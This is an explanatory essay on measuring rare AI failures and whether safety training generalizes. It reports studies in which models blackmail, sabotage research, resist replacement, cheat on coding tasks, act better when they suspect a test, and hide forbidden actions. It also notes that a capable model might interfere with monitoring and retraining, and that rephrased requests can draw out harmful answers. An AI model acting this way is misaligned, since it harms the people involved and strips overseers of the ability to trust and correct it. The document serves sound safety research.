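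Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which made them look safer than they were.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game and, in a gentler version, by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. A predictable model can still be dangerous, however. When they trained without a safeguard against raising the risk, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

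### Making rare failures common

Another approach is to sample from a modified model that fails more often and then correct for the modification. This is importance sampling, and it uses the same kind of reweighting as the estimate of risk under covariate shift in the previous section. If p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of answer a under the original and modified models, then

failure rate = average over answers from q of (p(a)/q(a)) · [1 if a is a failure, otherwise 0]

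Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million attempts and the modified one gives the same answer once in ten. Among 1,000 answers from the modified model, about 100 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/100,000. The estimate is therefore 100/(1,000 × 100,000), or one in a million. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would almost certainly contain no harmful answers.

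Angell and colleagues used this method to match the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, combine importance sampling with extrapolation. In one test, they fine-tuned a model to write code that compares secret tokens securely. Two thousand attempts typically produced no failure, but the failure rate could still be above zero. They measured failures in an altered version of the model that fails often, estimated how quickly the failure rate falls as the alteration is undone, and extrapolated to the original model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With about 1,000 labeled answers, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

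These methods need access to a model's weights or its full token probabilities, so outsiders can't apply them to most commercial models. They also depend on a judge that recognizes failures, and they can miss kinds of failure that the modified model doesn't reproduce. Reichherzer and colleagues found that this caused large errors in their importance-sampling estimates. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many very severe failures may itself be dangerous.

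Estimates of much lower rates are harder to check. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, Angell and colleagues put the probability of a harmful answer at about one in seven million, but the 10,000 direct samples they used for comparison are too few to confirm such a figure. Parulekar and Liu estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in models with one to four layers, where they had the true values for comparison. They split a rare event into a series of more common ones, much as eight steps with a probability of 1/10 each give one in 100 million. The best estimator depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. If underestimates are much worse than overestimates, a method that tends to overestimate can be preferable to a more accurate one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts methods from statistical physics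 to an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The rare event was a story that is very hard to read, so these methods have yet to be tested on safety failures in large models.

### Subgroup risk

Failures can also be concentrated in one group of inputs. The subgroup risk R_g(f) is the average loss on inputs from group g, and the expected risk is the average of the subgroup risks, weighted by the size of each group:

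R(f) = Σ P(g)·R_g(f)

A medical chatbot might receive 99% of its questions in English and 1% in Welsh, and give wrong answers to 1% of the English questions and 30% of the Welsh ones. Its expected risk is about 1.3%. If its training error was 0.5% in both languages, its overall generalization gap is about 0.8 percentage points, but its gap on Welsh questions is 29.5 points.

Each group needs its own test data. A held-out set of 10,000 questions contains only about 100 in Welsh. If the chatbot answered all 100 correctly, the 95% upper limit on its error rate in Welsh would be 3%, compared with the 0.03% limit that 10,000 correct answers in Welsh would give. For 95% confidence that the limits for 20 groups of this size all hold, each limit rises to ln(20/0.05)/100, or 6%.

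Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), a form of the robust optimization described in the previous section, minimizes the loss on the group where the model's loss is highest. It has the difficulty with large networks described there. It also usually requires a list of groups, so it may not protect a group that nobody thought to include.

### Adversarial risk

An attacker looks for the inputs on which a model fails, so their rarity under P offers little protection. Adversarial risk measures this by letting the attacker change each input within an allowed set B(x), such as all pictures that differ from x by a small amount in each pixel:

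R_adv(f) = E[max over x′ in B(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)]

The robust generalization gap is the adversarial risk minus the same risk measured on the training sample. Developers usually try to lower adversarial risk with adversarial training, in which they search for a harmful change to each training example and train the network on the changed version.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, showed that the robust gap can be large even when the ordinary gap is small. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network resisted attacks on almost all its training pictures but only 47% of the test pictures, though it classified about 87% of the test pictures correctly when they were unaltered.

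They also proved that this can happen in a very simple setting. Each input is a list of d numbers, made by adding random noise to a fixed pattern for the label +1 or to the opposite pattern for −1. The classifier multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results to get the weights w, and predicts the sign of w·x. An attacker who can shift every number by up to ε can reduce the score of the correct label by up to ε·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The table gives calculated results for d = 10,000, pattern entries of ±1, noise with a standard deviation of 5, and ε = 0.5.

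| Training examples | Ordinary error, new inputs | Error under attack, training inputs | Error under attack, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.01% | 0% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 0% | 71% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0% | about 0% |

When a model is trained on one example, most of each weight is noise. On a new input, the effects of this noise largely cancel over the 10,000 numbers, but an attacker can change the input so that they all add up. The training example is safe from this attack because the weights contain its own noise, which gives it a very high score. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs more data to resist such attacks. For a fixed perturbation size ε, the number of examples required grows roughly with √d, where d is the number of values in the input, although a single example is enough for low ordinary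 error.

Adversarial training also overfits in a way that ordinary training usually does not. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that the test error under attack on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.2% partway through training and then rose to 51.4%, while the training loss continued to fall. On ImageNet, the test error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They call this robust overfitting. Making the networks larger didn't prevent it. Stopping training when the test error under attack was lowest worked about as well as the more elaborate training methods of the time.

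*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, large enough networks can fit their training data under attack and still resist attacks on new data. It also concludes that some robust generalization gap is inevitable. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still describes robust generalization as a persistent challenge.

A low adversarial risk covers only the changes in B(x), and it is hard to say what that set should contain for language models. Even harmless-looking rewording can matter. Angell and colleagues used a separate model to rephrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways. The worst rephrasing of one request raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An attacker who tries many wordings needs only one that works and can then reuse it.

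### A loss that measures the wrong thing

All the risks above measure harm only if the loss is high for the outcomes people want to avoid. Otherwise, a model can have zero risk and zero gap and still do harm. Suppose a company labels a message as phishing only if an employee reported it. Phishing messages that deceived everyone are then labeled as ordinary mail, and a filter that matches every label will let the most convincing attacks through. A larger training sample or a held-out set labeled the same way contains the same mistake.

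Writing R* for the risk under the loss that people actually care about,

R*(f) = R̂(f) + [R(f) − R̂(f)] + [R*(f) − R(f)]

The first bracket is the generalization gap, and the second is the error in the loss itself. Estimating the second requires a different kind of measurement. For the filter, experts could investigate a random sample of unreported messages. Learned reward models are one source of error in the loss, and training against them can increase it.

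Schwarzer and Niekum made such a check in the password game. Their training penalized a model only for revealing the password in the first token of its reply, so the model could have learned to reveal it later. They therefore sampled 8,064 longer replies. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first token. The trained model never revealed it, so the check found no sign that the model had learned to reveal the password later.

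### When the average is the right quantity

For many uses, the average matters most. If a spelling checker makes a million small mistakes, the total harm is the average harm per use multiplied by the number of uses, regardless of which uses went wrong. Developers can also collect the mistakes and retrain the model, so even a change in the distribution raises errors only temporarily.

The theory of online learning, which studies models that keep learning while in use, makes this argument more precise. Let ρ be the most harm that a single decision can do, k the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. Under suitable assumptions, the total extra harm compared with a well-behaved model grows no faster than

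ρ·k·√T

Up to a constant factor, the formula gives an average of 0.01ρ per decision when k = 100 and T = 100 million, where ρ is the cost of the worst mistake. That is 10 cents if the worst mistake costs $10. Agent B's worst mistake costs $5 million, so its average is $50,000, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. The proof also requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so for them the formula is only a plausible guide.

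The argument fails when a single error is very harmful or irreversible, because retraining can't bring back lost data. It also fails if nobody notices the errors, as with the phishing messages that no employee reported. Delay matters more when many copies of a model share the same weights. An attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them before the developers respond, so errors that would each do little harm alone happen together. A capable model might even interfere with the monitoring or retraining meant to correct it.

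Errors that each do little harm can also add up to harm that is hard to reverse. For example, AI systems might make thousands of small changes to a company's software without anyone understanding their combined effect. Each change may be easy to undo on the day it is made, but by the time the harm appears, the company may no longer know which ones to undo.

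## Does safety training carry over to situations it did not cover?

Safety training can carry over to situations it did not cover, but how far depends on what the examples teach. In one 2026 experiment, training a model to give thoughtful advice in chats made it behave much better as an agent. In another, training on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs had no significant average effect in agent tasks. Such results are becoming harder to trust, because some models behave differently when a task looks like a test.

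### Gap and shift in trained conduct

In safety training, developers give a language model examples that pair each prompt with either a good answer to imitate or a reward for answering well. If the loss is 1 when the model does something its developers consider misconduct and 0 otherwise, the expected risk is the rate of misconduct under P, the distribution that supplied the safety examples.

Suppose P consists of chat messages that ask for help with a crime. Testing the model on held-out messages from P measures the generalization gap. A near evaluation, N, changes the situation slightly, for instance by using different wordings or crimes. A far evaluation, Q, changes it a lot. It might give the model control of a company's email account and let the model discover that the company plans to replace it.

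As before, the rise in the misbehavior rate from the training examples to the far evaluation is the gap plus the shift term. If the model misbehaves in 1% of training examples, 2% of held-out messages, 4% of near cases and 30% of far cases, the gap is 1 percentage point and the shift term is 28 points. A developer who ran only the near evaluation would see 2 of those 28 points.

"Near" and "far" are loose terms, because a test can resemble the training examples in one way and differ in another. Several experiments below test a familiar subject in a new format, such as an agent task instead of a chat.

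### Training close to the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model acts as an agent with a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to pursue it. The main score averages results from three tests, in which the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in 22% of cases.

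Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so agent tasks were far from the training distribution P. Kutasov and colleagues think that in these tasks the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. As evidence, they report that Sonnet 4 sabotaged research less often when the AI in the test was named Claude than when it had another name.

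They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and repeated the tests.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI resists the temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with responses that also reason about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
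| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first dataset had about 10,000 transcripts of the AI doing the right thing in situations much like the test, but training on it removed only a third of the misaligned actions. To get better responses for the second dataset, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, then deleted the instructions before training. The AI resisted temptation in both datasets, but it explained its reasons more fully in the second.

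In the advice dataset, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the model what to do. The model only gives advice and takes no action itself. One model wrote these conversations in several steps, the last of which was to rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this last step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, almost as high as with no added training. The quality of the answers therefore mattered far more than the topic of the conversations.

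The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger that resembled the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit, which covers a broader range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on the held-out audit measures. Anthropic had used such scenarios to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, that model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

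Kutasov and colleagues therefore warn against training on situations close to those in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time in each of 100 kinds of situation, and a test covers three of them. At first the test result is accurate for all 100. If developers then train on the three tested kinds and cut misbehaviour there to 1%, the test result falls to 1%, but the average over all 100 is still 19.4%. The model has hardly improved, and the test no longer measures its overall behaviour accurately, just as contamination makes tests of ability inaccurate.

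This problem also affects the advice result, but less. The researchers tried many datasets and compared them on the same three traps, so the traps served as a validation set. Luck in picking the best dataset could hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but that dataset may suit these traps better than it would suit others. The dataset and the traps are also close in subject, since both involve breaking rules and escaping oversight. The audit is a better check, but it too covers a finite list of failures, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

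### Training on documents about AI behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching good conduct before any chat training, by training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that follow it. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

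OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published by Tomek Korbak and colleagues in March 2026, reports much less carry-over. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and later training. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Two were midtrained on 230,000 documents each, one on documents about AIs that choose a good action and the other on documents about AIs that choose a bad one. The third skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training.

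| Test | Difference between the versions |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions close to the documents | Clear: good documents gave the best answers, bad ones the worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from a safety textbook | Smaller |
| Seven chat tests | Good and bad documents gave similar results on five; each did better on one |
| Agent tests | No significant difference on average |

On the chat tests, even the version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did at least as well as the version trained without such documents. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind make alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which may help it learn good behaviour later. The documents might also make the model better at recognizing tests, and the experiment did not control for this.

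Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first trained a model on documents that discuss a model spec, which is a developer's description of how its models should behave. They then fine-tuned the model on chats that follow the spec.

In a small experiment, two copies of a model were first trained on different documents explaining why an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical chats in which the assistant expressed the preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats fit both values equally well, so the documents determined which value each copy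 learned.

The researchers then tested agents that learn from a company's emails that they may be replaced, and that could do harm to prevent it. Training on the documents and then on ordinary chats reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the chats alone reduced the rates nearly as much. Training on chats that included written-out reasoning, without the documents, left rates of 48% and 14%.

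These agent tasks differ from the training chats in format, but the spec covered the behaviors they test, self-preservation and protecting one's goals. The advantage of training on the documents may also shrink with more fine-tuning data. Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents when it was fine-tuned on enough chats with written-out reasoning.

The table compares the three experiments with documents.

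| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI | Li, Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the documents | Claude's constitution; AIs that follow it | Fictional AIs that choose a good or a bad action | A spec on self-preservation and goals, with reasons |
| Amount | 14 million tokens of stories in one run | 340 million tokens | 41 million tokens in one run |
| Later training | General chats; in some runs also harmlessness | Mathematics, coding and reasoning | Chats that follow the spec |
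| Effect on agents | Blackmail fell from 65% to 19% | None on average | Misaligned actions fell by 47 to 63 points |

The later training probably explains part of the difference. OpenAI's models never saw examples of the conduct that the documents described, and Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents alone did much less than documents plus examples. But the lack of examples can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got a benefit when only general chats followed the documents. The amount of text can't explain the difference, since OpenAI used the most.

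Another likely cause is who the documents were about. Anthropic's documents described the character that the model would later play, whereas OpenAI's described invented AIs with names such as Astra. A model could learn how Astra behaves without applying it to itself. The choice of tests matters too. The two companies' results agree on blackmail, the one chat test on which OpenAI's good documents beat the bad ones. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time.

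The content of a spec can also affect how well training carries over. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared a spec that only listed five rules with one that also explained them and one that added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced misaligned actions. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. This fell to 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

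### Rewarding good conduct in ordinary conversations

The broadest evidence that safety training carries over comes from a 2026 OpenAI reinforcement learning experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with realistic conversations and rewarded the model for showing 15 traits in them, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

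On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The researchers then ran 53 other tests, which differed from the training data in format, subject and grading. The new model did better on 44 of them, and the average change across all 53 was a gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

In a stricter version of the experiment, the model was trained only on health conversations and tested on other subjects. The model did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests. On coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating, the share of honest attempts rose from 14% to 40%. Conversations about medication don't resemble coding tasks, so the model must have learned something more general than how to talk about health.

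To check whether the conversations themselves had caused the improvement, the researchers also trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they compared, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

Part of the improvement came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But in cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The researchers add that the tests may be closer to the training than they look, because honesty about medicine and about code could depend on the same underlying tendency. If so, a developer can train that tendency in one field and improve behavior in many.

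### When bad conduct spreads

Bad behavior can spread in the same way. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. It has since appeared after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even unpopular tastes in art and music.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect of harmful training weakens with distance from the training data. This conflicts with the common explanation that such training gives the model an evil persona, which would then show up everywhere. They measured distance inside the model before the harmful training.

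1. Run the original model on the harmful training prompts, record its internal activity as a list of numbers for each prompt, and average the lists.
2. Do the same for a new prompt, and calculate one minus the cosine similarity between its list and the average. The result is 0 if the two point in the same direction.
3. Fine-tune the model on the harmful data, let it answer the new prompt, and have another model rate how harmful the answer is.

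They did this for 822 real user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so answers to more distant prompts tended to be less harmful. Before the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07. When the researchers instructed models to be evil instead, harmfulness had no consistent relation with distance, which is evidence against the persona explanation.

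Differences in format also added to the distance. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, cut the misalignment rate by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

The correlation overstates how well one can predict a single answer, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts. Small changes to a prompt, such as adding a few random tokens at the end, could also greatly change how harmful the answers were, and these effects had almost no relation to distance. All the training was by imitation, so the result may not apply to reinforcement learning. The result also doesn't show whether good conduct fades with distance in the same way.

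Training a model to have good traits may partly protect it against this kind of spread. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had been through trait training and one that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. On three general alignment tests, the first lost 7 to 16 points and the second lost 27 to 46. Because the second model had less training overall, we can't tell whether the traits or the extra training reduced the loss.

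### Forecasting the effect before training

If the spread of bad conduct follows regular patterns, developers might be able to predict it from the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a failure, such as flattery or deception, clearly more common. The answer was yes in about 22% of the cases they used for scoring.

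Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. The score is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appears than to one where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast how training would affect them did worse than guessing.

A more structured method scored 0.80. An AI auditor reads samples of the dataset and estimates how coherently the dataset pushes a model towards the failure and how strongly towards misbehaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these estimates with how often the failure has appeared in other training runs and how often the model already shows it. The researchers fitted the formula to weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones with new datasets, which is the situation a developer would face.

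The method was right 69.7% of the time on a test with equal numbers of yes and no answers, which is well above chance but too weak to rely on. If its error rate is the same for both answers, then among 100 planned training runs, of which 22 would cause a failure, it would correctly flag about 15 of the 22 and falsely flag about 24 of the other 78.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a public collection of chats. All four models they tried gave fewer bad answers to multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning on the remaining examples than after fine-tuning on the full set. But when an automated auditor held long conversations with one of the models, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that their forecasts may not transfer well to open-ended behaviour because they defined failures by multiple-choice answers.

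### From answers to actions

In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) dispute the assumption behind multiple-choice safety tests that a model's answers about a situation indicate what it would do in that situation. In one of their examples, a questionnaire tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. A real agent would see a stream of lunch plans, policy documents and emails, one of which mentions an update to a new model. Nobody would point out that the agent could copy itself or that this raises a moral question.

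Compared with a chat model, an agent receives longer and messier inputs, can take many more actions, gets feedback over many steps, and often plans or uses stored memories before it acts. Any of these differences can change behaviour. In some studies, models refused harmful requests in chats but carried them out as agents.

They argue that safety training has the same weakness, because it usually rewards single answers to short prompts. In one study they cite, standard training of this kind made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. OpenAI's experiment with documents had a similar result, with clear differences on multiple-choice questions but none on average in agent tasks.

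Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues and by Li, Wichers and colleagues show that this isn't inevitable, since training on chats without tools greatly improved their agents' behavior. Format still made some difference. The model improved somewhat faster on the agent tests when Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to ordinary safety chats. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their own evidence preliminary. Until more is known, a model's questionnaire answers are weak evidence of how it will behave as an agent, and developers who want to know that need to test it as an agent.

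Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgment comes from a team that investigates Claude's failures, and it has no measured rate behind it. But the failures it describes happened outside artificial dilemmas, when Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

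### When a model can tell tests from use

Even a realistic agent test gives a wrong result if the model recognizes the test and behaves differently because of it. A held-out estimate assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same distribution. If the model can tell them apart, their distributions differ, however carefully the developers chose the test cases.

Suppose a model misbehaves at rate r₁ when it suspects a test and at rate r₂ when it doesn't. It suspects a test in a share a of test cases and a share b of real ones. If nothing else differs between them, then

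rate in use − rate in tests = (a − b)·(r₂ − r₁)

Suppose a model never misbehaves on inputs it classifies as tests, misbehaves on 5% of other inputs, and never classifies real use as a test. If it identifies 40% of test cases as tests, its measured rate of misbehavior is 3%. If it identifies 90% of them, the measured rate is 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use. A larger test would not correct this bias.

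If the model recognizes every test, we can't tell from the results whether it always behaves well or does so only in tests, by the earlier argument about two predictors.

This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. If every safety scenario in training looks artificial, behaving well everywhere and behaving well only in artificial scenarios earn the same reward, just as going to the coin and going to the end did in the example of goal misgeneralization. Training on scenarios that resemble the tests could therefore make the problem worse.

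The latest figures come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on how it tested the model. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined its models' internal activity during automated audits. It counted the transcripts in which a model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice.

| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
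|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures show how often suspicion affected a choice, but not whether the model would otherwise have behaved worse. In the formula above, they help estimate a but not r₂ − r₁. cheema criticizes the system card for offering little or no estimate of that difference.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment comparing how often models cheated on a tempting task with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. It comes from a single task, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave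 well. The 34% may also underestimate cheating in real use, since Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test even without the line.

Developers can't solve the problem by discarding transcripts in which the model mentions a test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 often recognized tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this unspoken awareness may be more common than the company believes.

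Tests based on real conversations contain fewer clues that they are tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues used came from real user traffic, and their trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. The average improvement across the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37. The model's ability to recognize artificial tests could explain part of that difference, although the tests also measured different things. Real traffic seldom includes the rare, high-stakes situations that matter most for safety, so developers also need ways to oversee models in use.
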